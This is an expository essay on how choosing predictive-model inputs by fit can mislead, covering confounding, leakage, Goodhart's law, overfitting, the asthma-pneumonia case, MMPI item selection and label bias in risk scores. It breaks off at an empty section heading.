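# Choosing a model's inputs by how well they fit the outcome: how it misleads and how to detect it

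## How an input can fit an outcome without measuring its cause

A predictive model estimates an outcome from other recorded facts, such as the winner of a match from the statistics of play or a patient's illness from test results. A common rule for choosing these inputs is to keep those that bring the predictions closer to the recorded outcomes. This rule can mislead. In the National Football League, for example, teams that run with the ball more often also win more often. Rudy (2013), in *Correlation Is not Causation*, fitted a model to the first nine weeks of the 2013 season in which a team with 10 running plays had a 6.8% chance of winning and a team with 50 had a 97.6% chance. But over the first three quarters, winners and losers ran almost equally often, averaging 20.8 and 18.8 runs. In the fourth quarter, winners averaged 9.7 runs and losers 4.1, because a running play keeps the clock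 moving and a team that is already ahead wants time to run out. Most of the extra runs resulted from being ahead, so the model is not a reason for a coach to call more of them.

The count of running plays is an input to this model, a variable the model uses to make its prediction. Machine-learning texts often call an input a "feature". The target is the recorded outcome that the modeller trains the model to predict, here the win. The underlying process is whatever produces that outcome, which in football is mostly the strength of the two teams. Fit is how closely the predictions match the target on a given set of data.

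A model nearly always fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data. Part of any sample is noise, variation that will not repeat in a new sample, and a flexible model can match the noise along with the pattern. Modellers therefore keep some cases out of training and test the model on these held-out data. When cases are scarce, they use cross-validation, splitting the data into, say, five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and rotating until each part has served once as the test. Held-out data become a less reliable test when they are reused, because someone who checks fifty versions of a model against the same cases and keeps the best is partly choosing the version that happens to suit those cases. Kaggle competitions guard against this with two held-out sets, as Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) describe in an analysis of more than a hundred competitions. Entrants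 score themselves repeatedly against one set for a public ranking, and the organisers use the other only once, for the final result.

A common score for yes-or-no targets is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, not on whether the predicted probabilities are right, so a model that gave every eventual winner a 51% chance and every loser 50% would score 1.

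### Five routes from an input to a target

The simplest reason an input follows a target is that the input causes the target. An injury to the quarterback, who throws the passes, lowers a team's chances of winning, so the injury report gives a model information about one cause of the result.

An input may instead share a cause with the target, which statisticians call a confounder. A rich club can afford both a good squad and a new stadium, so the age of the stadium helps predict results, but moving a weak squad into a new stadium will not improve its results much. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures the risk with a simulation in which the target is Y = 2U + Z + noise. The model receives a noisy reading of U and a second input that tracks Z, with a sign that the experimenters control. They train the model on data where the second input rises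 with Z, and the error is low. When they flip the sign, the mean squared error on the new data is about 18 times the training error. A larger training sample does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a relation that no longer holds.

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) examines inputs that stand in for a cause nobody recorded. Including such an input improves prediction as long as its link to the missing cause holds. A model limited to the recorded causes predicts better only when something disrupts that link badly enough. It is therefore better to monitor such an input for disruption than to ban it.

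Running plays late in a football match also fit the outcome, but because they result from it, or at least from the lead that usually becomes the outcome. Automatic selection does not protect against this. In college football, *Partially Constrained Group Variable Selection to Adjust for Complementary Unit Performance* (2022) reports that a variable-selection procedure consistently picked rushing attempts (running plays), and gives reverse causality as the most likely reason.

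Predicting a cause from its consequences is often sensible, as when a doctor reasons from symptoms to an illness. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) calls this anti-causal prediction and gives the example of judging a writer's opinion from the words it produced. But these predictions can become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with an illness and 10% of people without it. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with the symptom has a 90% chance of being ill. In a clinic where a tenth are ill, the chance is only 50%. The illness produces the symptom in the same way in both clinics, and the AUC is 0.9 in both, so a modeller who looked only at AUC would miss the change.

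Leakage is information about the answer that the model is given but would not have in real use. For example, a hospital might train a model to flag pneumonia at admission, using records that include whether the patient received antibiotics. That field predicts pneumonia very well because a doctor filled it in after making the diagnosis. An input can be both a consequence of the outcome and leakage, as this one is. It is leakage because its value arrives after the model has to predict. Similarly, running plays are leakage in a forecast made before kick-off, though they are a legitimate input to a description of a finished match.

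Finally, an input can fit the outcome by chance. If we flip a coin for each of fifty matches, the correlation between the flips and the results will typically be around 0.14, positive or negative. If we repeat this with a hundred sets of flips, the strongest correlation will be nearly 0.4, large enough to be mistaken for a real finding in many fields.

Testing on held-out data from the same source exposes chance correlations but little else. The coin flips lose their correlation on new matches because it arose by chance. Inputs that cause the target, share a cause with it or result from it keep their correlation, because the process that linked them to the target in the old sample also operates in the new one. The antibiotics field also passes, and may be the best input on the list, because the held-out records come from the same archive, where doctors had already filled it in. It fails when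 the model is used on live patients, because the field is still blank at that point.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about measures that stop working comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks started to set targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted online, that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock, but the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

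Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" resting on limited observation. Part of the pattern may not even need the pressure. Of several measures of money, the one with the steadiest record probably owed some of its steadiness to luck, and so had furthest to fall. The version that most people now quote is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is something people aim at, and has nothing to do with the target of a predictive model.)

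In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. In their setup, a regulator cannot observe its goal G, so it keeps whatever scores above a threshold on a proxy M.

Regressional Goodhart occurs with any imperfect proxy M that equals the goal G plus noise. A case that scores very high on M probably has a high G, and probably also has noise that raised its score. If G and the noise are both normally distributed, and the variance of G is three times that of the noise, then on average a quarter of the case's distance above the mean on M is due to noise.

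In the extremal form, selection leads into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Sometimes the modeller has fitted a straight line to a curve that is nearly straight over the observed range. Sometimes the relation itself changes, so that G equals M + x up to some level of M and M + y above it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a formula linking measured wind to damage is inaccurate in the worst storms.

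The causal form requires somebody to intervene, whereas the regressional and extremal forms require only selection. For example, if a teacher alters the grades, M changes without any change in learning, and the grades no longer measure it. A regulator might hold constant a variable on the path from goal to metric, which breaks the connection between them. An intervention can also change a shared cause. Two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at tests in general. If a teacher drills everybody in test-taking, pupils differ less in that skill, and a score on one test predicts the other less well.

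Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. The regulator's proxy is M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is irrelevant to it. By selecting for high M, the regulator also selects for high X, and an agent who knows this can make X correlate with what the agent wants. Incentives produce a related effect. In one example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat only as a story, a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) work out a version for predictive models, in which nobody manipulates the training data but people adjust their inputs once the model is used to score them.

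The five routes line up with these forms roughly as follows.

| How the input follows the target | Held-out data, same source | What breaks it later | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes it | Passes | Values beyond the range seen in training | Extremal |
| Shares a cause with it | Passes | Someone changes the input, or its link to the shared cause shifts | Causal if someone acts, otherwise extremal |
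| Is a consequence of it | Passes | Someone changes the input, or the base rate moves | Causal if someone acts |
| Contains leaked information | Can pass | The information is missing when the model has to predict | None fits well |
| Matches by chance | Fails | | Regressional |

Choosing inputs by fit matches Goodhart's law only loosely. The modeller is optimising, but only by selecting among existing columns, which changes nothing in the world and involves no gaming. At that stage, only the regressional form of the law is certain to be at work, with measured fit as M and fit on future cases as G. The causal and adversarial forms can arise only once someone uses the model. For example, including running plays in a regression doesn't weaken their correlation with wins, but the correlation would weaken if coaches read the regression and called more running plays because of it.

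Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that causal problems can arise without an intervention, because training a model without knowledge of the causal structure is enough to make the proxy diverge from the goal. Confounding is one of the three structures they study. The sign-flip simulation also suggests this, since the damage came from a change of setting, not from anyone acting on the model's output. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify that case as extremal Goodhart, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about labels.

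Critics disagree about whether the regressional form should count as a form of Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that selecting on an imperfect measure doesn't make the measure any worse. For example, tall people are on average better at basketball, and choosing the tallest still gives better players than choosing at random. This is a fair point about Goodhart's remark, but it matters less to a modeller, who wants to know how good the chosen inputs are and will overestimate them.

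### The comparison with overfitting

Overfitting means matching the noise in the training data, and machine-learning researchers have compared it to Goodhart's law. The modeller wants accuracy on new cases but cannot train on cases that have not happened yet, so the score on old cases serves as a proxy. At first both scores rise, because old and new cases share a pattern. Once the model has learned that pattern, the proxy can rise further only by matching noise, and accuracy on new cases levels off. Often it then falls. This goes further than Strathern's claim, since a measure can stop being informative without doing any harm. To limit overfitting, modellers commonly stop training when the score on held-out cases starts to fall, or add a penalty that keeps the model's coefficients small.

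The fall is common but not universal. A curve with ten adjustable numbers has to swing back and forth between ten noisy points to pass through them all. A curve with only four adjustable numbers cannot follow the noise, and one with ten thousand often passes through every point smoothly.

The effect of heavy selection on the goal also depends on how the errors are distributed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as goal plus error and study the expected goal among cases whose proxy exceeds a threshold m. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, with variances a and b (b smaller than a) and covariance c, the expected goal grows in proportion to m, at the rate (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They call this case benign because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group falls towards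 zero. They also construct an example with a heavy-tailed error, one that occasionally takes enormous values, in which the largest errors tend to come with the smallest goals. In that example, the expected goal falls towards its minimum as m rises, because nearly all the cases with the highest proxy values got there through error.

Held-out data expose overfitting because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different data. But when the proxy itself diverges from the goal, the model can keep improving at the proxy on both old and new cases, so the held-out score keeps rising. This difference matters more for choosing inputs. Rudy's model of running plays would probably have done about as well on the rest of the 2013 season as on the first nine weeks, and neither stopping the training early nor penalising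 the coefficients would have shown a coach which was the cause and which the effect.

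## Deciding whether the model is for forecasting, measuring or acting

Teams run the ball more when they are ahead, and whether that matters depends on what the model is for. Someone who missed a match and wants to guess the winner from the statistics should use the number of running plays. Someone who wants to know which team is better should trust that number less, and a coach who wants to win more often should not act on it at all. These uses are hard to separate in real football because nobody knows how much skill and luck went into a result, but we can set those amounts ourselves in an invented league.

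### One league, three uses

Suppose each team has a skill S that stays the same from season to season, and a luck L that changes every season. The two are independent, each has variance 1, and a team's results are W = S + L. A modeller has three statistics to use as inputs, each with its own independent error:

- Shot share, C, is the team's share of all the shots in its matches. It equals S plus an error with variance 0.5.
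- Finishing luck, F, is how far the team's goals exceed what its shots would normally bring. It equals L plus an error with variance 0.25.
- Clock-running plays, K, are the plays a team uses to run down the time when it is ahead. They equal W plus an error with variance 0.5.

A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Shot share and results have only S in common, so their covariance is 1. Their variances are 1.5 and 2, so their correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58. The other correlations follow in the same way.

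| Input | With this season's results | With next season's results | With skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot share, C | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Finishing luck, F | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock-running plays, K | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

A modeller who ranks the inputs by fit to this season's results will put clock-running plays first and shot share last. But for forecasting next season or measuring skill, shot share is the best of the three and finishing luck is useless on its own.

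Suppose the modeller starts with shot share and adds finishing luck. R-squared, the share of the variance in this season's results that the predictions account for, rises from 0.33 to 0.73. But the correlation between the predictions and next season's results falls from 0.58 to 0.39. The regression gives finishing luck a weight of 0.8, and since next season's luck is unrelated to this season's, that part of the prediction is noise. Holding out half the teams would not reveal the problem, because finishing luck explains this season's results equally well for the teams in the other half. The modeller has to test the predictions on a later season.

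F predicts nothing by itself, but it can still improve a forecast if the model is trained on the right target. If the modeller fits all three inputs to this season's results, the predictions have a correlation of 0.45 with next season's, which is worse than shot share alone. If the modeller instead trains the same inputs on pairs of seasons, with the later season's results as the target, the correlation is 0.62. (Someone who knew S exactly would get 0.71.) The weight on finishing luck changes from +0.39 to −0.26, because clock-running plays reflect both skill and luck, and F helps the model subtract the luck.

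In this league, forecasting and measuring favour the same inputs because skill is the only advantage that lasts from year to year. Real teams can also keep a rich owner or a weak division. A forecaster wants inputs that capture these advantages, but someone rating the players does not. No one can observe S in a real league, so analysts look at a statistic's reliability, meaning how closely repeated measurements of the same team agree.

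Acting differs from forecasting and measuring because the coach needs to know what raises S, and none of these correlations shows that. Ordering more clock-running plays (K) would not improve results, even though a regression of results on K alone gives a slope of 0.8, because results are S + L and the extra plays change neither. Telling players to shoot from anywhere would raise shot share (C), the best measure of skill in the table, but would leave S unchanged.

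Luck should count when a rating is used to reward results. Each spring a committee chooses the field for the main American college basketball tournament, and fans complain when it leaves out a team that KenPom, a predictive rating system, ranks highly. Wieland, in *Don't use KenPom to select the NCAA Tournament field*, argues that the places should go to the teams with the best results this season, even if other teams would be favoured to beat them. Predictive ratings forecast better partly because they use information from before the season, including how good a team was in earlier years. Using them for selection would therefore favour teams with a successful past and teams from strong conferences. Wieland prefers a statistic that compares a team's results with those expected of a borderline tournament team against the same opponents, and recommends using KenPom to predict the tournament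 games.

### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, draws a related distinction in statistics between explanatory modelling, which tests a causal theory, and predictive modelling, which estimates the outcomes of new cases. In an explanatory model, the inputs stand for supposed causes, and the theory largely determines the form of the equation. In a predictive model, the inputs need only be associated with the outcome, and the modeller can let the data determine the form. But to avoid leakage, the inputs have to be available when the prediction is made.

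Whether a model of auction prices should include the number of bidders depends on the question it is meant to answer. Shmueli describes an explanatory study of 461 eBay coin auctions, which related the final price to inputs such as the opening bid, the length of the auction and the seller's ratings. The number of bidders probably affects the price, but the researchers left it out because it depends on the bidders' own choices. Someone forecasting the price before the auction opens must also leave it out, because nobody knows it yet. Halfway through the auction, the number of bidders so far is known and useful, so a forecaster should include it.

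Even missing data can be a good predictor. A gap in a company's accounts makes its profits harder to explain, but it may help an investigator predict fraud.

More surprisingly, a model that leaves out a real cause can predict better than the correct one. The expected squared error on a new case has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

The noise remains even if the model is perfect. Bias is the error from using the wrong equation, and estimation variance is the error from having to estimate the coefficients from a limited sample. Suppose the outcome really depends on two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Leaving out x₂ adds bias, but it also removes a coefficient that the modeller would have had to estimate. For cases like those in the sample, Shmueli's condition for the smaller model to predict better comes down to

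σ² > b²R

where σ² is the variance of the noise, b is the true coefficient of x₂, and R is the sum of squares of the part of x₂ that x₁ cannot account for.

Suppose there are 20 cases, and the inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. R is then about 20 × (1 − 0.81) = 3.8. If the noise also has variance 1, leaving out x₂ improves the predictions whenever b is smaller than about 0.51. With 200 cases the threshold falls to 0.16. So if the true value of b is 0.4, leaving out x₂ improves the predictions with 20 cases but worsens them with 200. When cross-validation favours dropping an input, it is therefore only weak evidence that the input has no effect, especially in a small or noisy sample with closely related inputs.

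Researchers often overlook the distinction between explaining and predicting. Shmueli cites a search of 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information-systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those built or tested a predictive model properly. A common mistake is to report R-squared on the data used to fit the model and call it predictive power.

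A model can have some explanatory power and some predictive power, and researchers should report both. Shmueli doesn't conclude that explanation should come before prediction. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly put the Earth at the centre, but it was still good enough for navigation at sea. Prediction can also help improve a theory. If a flexible model forecasts much better than one built from the accepted theory, the theory probably leaves something out.

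### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each patient. But a third method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

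The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The rule was therefore right as a forecast of deaths under the usual care. But the project's aim was to use its forecasts to decide who would get that care, and to make that decision the hospital needs to know the risk a patient would face at home.

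Suppose that pneumonia kills 5% of asthma patients who go to intensive care and 20% of those who stay at home. If nearly all the asthma patients in the records went to intensive care, a model trained on these records will predict a risk of about 5% for them. A hospital that sent them home because of this low figure would quadruple their death rate.

The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as removing that input, but they worried that the networks might have learned other such patterns that they could not see. For instance, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment, and a network might have given them a low risk for the same reason. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but they could see that weight and change it by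 hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can check whether each curve makes sense. They trained it on 46 inputs from 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Patients without a recorded blood test for urea had a lower predicted risk too, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

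Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Both repairs will probably lower the score on held-out data a little, because the held-out patients with asthma also went to intensive care. A modeller who kept the best-scoring version would therefore put the dangerous curve back. Deleting the curve is also only a partial repair, because it gives a patient with asthma the same risk as a similar patient without it. The true risk at home is higher, but the records contain too few untreated asthma patients to show by how much. If the modeller deletes the asthma input and retrains the model, related inputs such as wheezing may take over some of its effect.

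Some decisions need only a forecast. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of carrying an umbrella, which has no effect on whether it rains, and argued that many policy problems are like this. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reply that few are. They report finding no problem in their analysis where someone could identify the best intervention without thinking about causes. This seems too strong as a general rule, since a shop can order ice cream based on a weather forecast. But Wang and colleagues are concerned with decisions about individual people, where the purpose of acting is often to change the outcome that the model predicts, as it is in hospital admission.

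An accurate forecast of who needs help doesn't show which help would work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from education. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out suggested that it had little or no effect on them. The trial is stronger evidence, but it tested the advice together with the data behind it, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed.

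### Choosing the questions in a personality test

Psychologists were choosing inputs by fit long before machine learning. The best-known result is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley introduced in the early 1940s as a questionnaire of several hundred true-or-false statements. To build a scale for a diagnosis, they compared the answers of patients who had it with those of non-patients, and kept the statements that the two groups answered differently, whether or not those statements had any obvious connection with the illness. Psychologists call this method empirical keying. Here, each answer is an input and the diagnosis is the target.

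The method addressed a weakness in earlier questionnaires, which mostly used questions that seemed to reflect a trait. People could easily see what these questions were meant to measure and adjust their answers, and the scores were often only weakly related to anything outside the test.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at Minnesota, argued for the new method in a 1945 article that *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2005) calls "impassioned". According to a University of Minnesota timeline (2022), his core argument was that an answer on a test is a piece of verbal behaviour in its own right, and research can discover what goes with it. Suppose that depressed patients mark "true" beside "I sleep badly" more often than other people do. They may sleep badly, or they may only remember sleeping badly. On Meehl's view, a psychologist can use the answer without settling which is true, as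 long as it separates depressed patients from other people. In 1946 Drake used the same approach to build a scale for social introversion, keeping the statements that clearly separated groups of college students.

A close fit to the outcome is a good reason to include an input if the purpose is to sort new patients who resemble the old ones. It is a weaker reason if the purpose is to measure depression. People in hospital may sleep badly because the wards are noisy, in which case a question about sleep would separate patients from visitors without measuring their illness.

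Revelle and Garner's broader criticism, in *Measurement*, is that tests of this kind needed a new validation study for every outcome someone wanted to predict. Many doctoral students wrote dissertations on such studies, but the studies did not seem to produce lasting knowledge. Psychologists later turned to construct validity, which asks whether a test measures the trait that a theory says it should. Lee Cronbach and Meehl himself wrote a founding paper of that approach in 1955.

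A scale can predict well without measuring any one thing, as an example that Revelle and Garner use for another purpose shows. In a survey about everyday activities, sewing on a button and making a bed had a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and of 0.63 and 0.53 with the respondent's gender. Doing repairs and changing fuses had a correlation of 0.70 with each other, and of −0.61 and −0.65 with gender. All four questions would easily pass a test of fit. But the correlations between the first pair of questions and the second were only about −0.1. If we add up the answers, counting the last two in reverse, someone who does all four activities gets the same middling score as someone who does none. The total is useful for guessing a person's gender, but it doesn't place people on a single scale of masculinity or femininity.

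The MMPI had a similar problem because its clinical scales overlapped and each mixed several kinds of content. In 2003 Auke Tellegen and others published restructured scales meant to be more distinct. These have 60% fewer items, correlate less with each other and predict somewhat better in some comparisons. The inventory is still in use, and the *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Technical Manual* (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020) documents its current edition.

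Choosing inputs by fit doesn't necessarily produce better predictions than choosing them by content. Lewis Goldberg compared the methods in 1972, and Burisch (1978), in *Construction strategies for multiscale personality inventories*, repeated the comparison with 138 students. Burisch built scales from one pool of questions in three ways: by fit to an outside criterion, by which questions people tended to answer alike, and by what the questions seemed to measure. Burisch then tested how well each scale matched ratings by the students' peers on 21 traits. As in Goldberg's study, the method made very little difference, but choosing by content took much less work and gave considerably shorter scales.

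Broughton (1981), in *Comparative validity of a prototype scale construction strategy*, compared six methods of choosing a scale's items, including random selection, on 234 men from fraternities at the University of British Columbia. The 21 outcomes included peer ratings, university grades and nominations for leadership. The "prototype" method, which keeps the items that people consider most typical of a trait, predicted best. It did better than choosing by fit and significantly better than the ordinary way of choosing by content.

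These results count against the idea that fit is always the best guide to prediction, but both studies were small for a test of choosing by fit, which needs a large sample to tell useful items from ones that fit by chance. The questions that reflect dominance or friendliness are also easy to recognise. Students rating each other on these traits have little reason to lie, whereas a psychiatric patient may have strong reasons to hide or exaggerate an illness.

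That second concern is why psychologists have argued for so long about the MMPI's "subtle" items, whose wording gives no hint of what the scale measures. Only a test of fit would have selected them. Supporters hoped that subtle items would be harder to fake, while critics suspected that many had been selected by chance. Suppose that 100 of 500 statements are related to a diagnosis, and that the test selects 80 of them. If it also selects 5% of the other 400, the scale will have 100 items, 20 of them chosen by chance. Most of those 20 will look subtle, because they have nothing to do with the diagnosis.

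Researchers have tested this by scoring the two kinds of item separately. In *Do face-valid items have more predictive validity than subtle items?*, Gynther, Burkhart and Hovanitz (1979) divided the scale for antisocial tendencies into obvious, neutral and subtle items and compared how well each part predicted a relevant outcome. In *The Predictive Validity of Subtle and Obvious Empirically Derived Psychological Test Items*, Worthington and Schlottmann (1986) made a similar comparison with 100 male students, partly under instructions to fake, when subtle items should have an advantage. In *The validity of MMPI subtle and obvious items in psychiatric patients*, Hovanitz and Jordan-Brown (1986) scored four clinical scales with and without the subtle items for 73 psychiatric inpatients, with diagnoses and drug treatment among the criteria.

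The findings of this research conflict, and the subtle items lack strong support. Some evidence favours them. Scott, Schlottmann and Brunetti, for example, found in *Treatment Correlates of the MMPI Subtle and Obvious Scores* that several groups of subtle items added to what the other scores could predict about how treatment went. But they had only 25 clients and 22 therapists. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to pass the usual 5% test, and when researchers try several scores against several outcomes, one or two may pass by luck. Nor would a poor showing by the subtle items prove that content is enough, because the obvious items had also passed the test of fit before they entered the scale.

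## Checking that the recorded target is the quantity wanted

The psychologists who chose the MMPI's statements by how well they fit the diagnoses relied on those diagnoses being right. If doctors at the time had diagnosed depression more readily in poor patients than in equally depressed rich ones, statements about money worries would have separated patients from non-patients well and entered the depression scale. Testing the scale on more patients from the same hospital would have supported that choice, because the same doctors had diagnosed those patients too.

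A proxy target is a recorded outcome that stands in for the quantity the modeller cares about. Modellers use proxy targets because the real quantity is often expensive or impossible to record. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its files show only who was arrested. Machine-learning researchers call the recorded target a "label", and label bias is systematic error in the label as a measure of the quantity wanted.

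Including every available input is a common approach to risk models, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) that it often fails when the target is a proxy for the quantity wanted. Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar, sums up the thinking behind the approach in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) as "Let's just give the model access to as much data as possible." A useful input should improve the predictions, and a useless one should get a weight close to zero. This reasoning is right if the target is the quantity wanted and there is enough data to avoid overfitting.

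### How a better fit can make a model worse

Let B be how much a person offends and Z how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. Suppose B and Z are independent, each with variance 1, and that B stays the same over time. Both offending and policing lead to arrests, so the past arrest record is X = B + Z + error, and future arrests are Y′ = B + Z + error. The two errors are independent and also have variance 1. The modeller wants to predict B but has to train on Y′.

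| Inputs and training target | Correlation with future arrests | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past record | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Past record and policing, trained on arrests | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Past record and policing, trained on behaviour | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Adding policing as an input improves the forecast of arrests but makes the model a worse guide to behaviour. If X is a person's past record and Z is the level of policing in their neighbourhood, the best prediction is (X + Z)/2 for arrests and (X − Z)/2 for behaviour. Take two people with a past record of 2, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood (Z = 1) and one from a lightly policed neighbourhood (Z = −1). The model trained on arrests predicts 1.5 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. But the first person needed fewer offences to build up the same record, so the best estimates of their behaviour are 0.5 for the first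 and 1.5 for the second. A judge who used the arrest forecast to decide who was more dangerous would pick the wrong person.

These are the weights that the model would reach with unlimited data, so overfitting plays no part. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general formula. Call the quantity wanted Y, the proxy target Y′, the inputs already in the model X, and the candidate input Z. The smaller model predicts Ŷ_X = E[Y′ | X], the average of the proxy among cases with the same X. The larger one predicts Ŷ_XZ = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Their Theorem 1 gives the change in squared error on the real quantity when the modeller adds Z:

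E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = (E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)]

The large bracket on the right is the amount by which Z reduces the error on the proxy, and it is never negative. The covariance in the last term is positive only if the larger model's predictions tend to rise with the real quantity among cases with the same X. Otherwise, adding Z increases the error on the real quantity unless it leaves the predictions unchanged. In the arrest example, adding policing reduces the squared error on arrests by 1/6, and the covariance is −1/6. The squared error on behaviour therefore rises by 1/6 + 2/6 = 1/2, from 1 to 1.5.

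Corollary 1 covers a single input that enters the prediction linearly, so that Ŷ_XZ = f(X) + cZ. Leaving Z out reduces the error on the real quantity if E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] is zero, or if

sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)])

The modeller should drop an input if, among otherwise similar cases, it correlates positively with the proxy but negatively with the real quantity, or the reverse.

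An input Z can do harm even when its covariances with the real quantity and with the proxy, given X, have the same sign. In the linear case, adding Z helps only if the first covariance is more than half the second. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulate arrests that depend equally on policing and behaviour. Under their equations, the corollary guarantees that leaving policing out is better if its correlation with behaviour is below about 0.09. But leaving it out still reduces the squared error until the correlation reaches about 0.38.

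More inputs help when the error in the proxy is independent noise. Suppose Y′ = Y + S, where S is independent of X and Z. Then E[Y′ | X, Z] = E[Y | X, Z] + E[S], so the model learns the right relation, shifted by a constant, and adding Z cannot increase its expected error on Y. If the court had a survey of offending with purely random errors, a model trained on it would give policing its correct weight of −½, and policing would be a valuable input because it would correct the past record.

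### Arrests and health spending

Whether policing belongs in a real model depends on how policing varies with unrecorded offences among people with the same record. The court has no data on those offences, so the modeller can calculate only how policing varies with arrests among those people.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore tried a range of assumptions. They took 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019 and trained two models to predict rearrest. One used age and the number of past arrests, and the other added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They then simulated who would really reoffend, setting the probability to

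logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

where Z is 1 in a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, this gives 43% outside such a district. Inside one, it gives 21% if ρ is −1. The smaller model had the higher AUC on simulated offending whenever ρ was negative, and the larger model won once ρ was sufficiently positive.

This experiment cannot show which value of ρ is right. Some outside evidence supports the idea that policing distorts the record. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that neighbourhoods differed in speeding tickets even after adjusting for how much people sped. But police may patrol a district because more people offend there, which would raise ρ. A jail that only needs to forecast how many people the police will bring in should include the district as an input,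 because arrests are then the quantity wanted.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted future medical spending as a proxy for medical need. But white patients had better access to care and cost more than equally sick Black patients, so the tool was less likely to select Black patients than white patients with the same need. The researchers recommended training on a more direct measure of need.

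Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested how much a modeller could gain by changing only the inputs, using the same study's public data, which is synthetic but approximates the original records. They trained two models to predict spending. The larger had 150 inputs, including current health, past spending, age, sex and race, and the smaller kept only the 128 inputs on current health. They then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

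This is good evidence against the 22 dropped inputs as a group, though some might be useful individually. The test also relies on a proxy for need, since it counts diagnoses and a patient has to see a doctor to get one. If doctors miss more chronic disease in Black patients, the count understates their need too.

The best remedy is to record the quantity wanted. If that is impractical for the whole population, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest recording it for a subset, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare two models. If that is also impossible, a modeller can simulate the real quantity under a range of plausible assumptions, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did for offending. They advise particular caution with inputs that have no obvious bearing on the risk, because these tend to do little to help predict the real quantity and may do harm.

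### Ageing clocks and brain age

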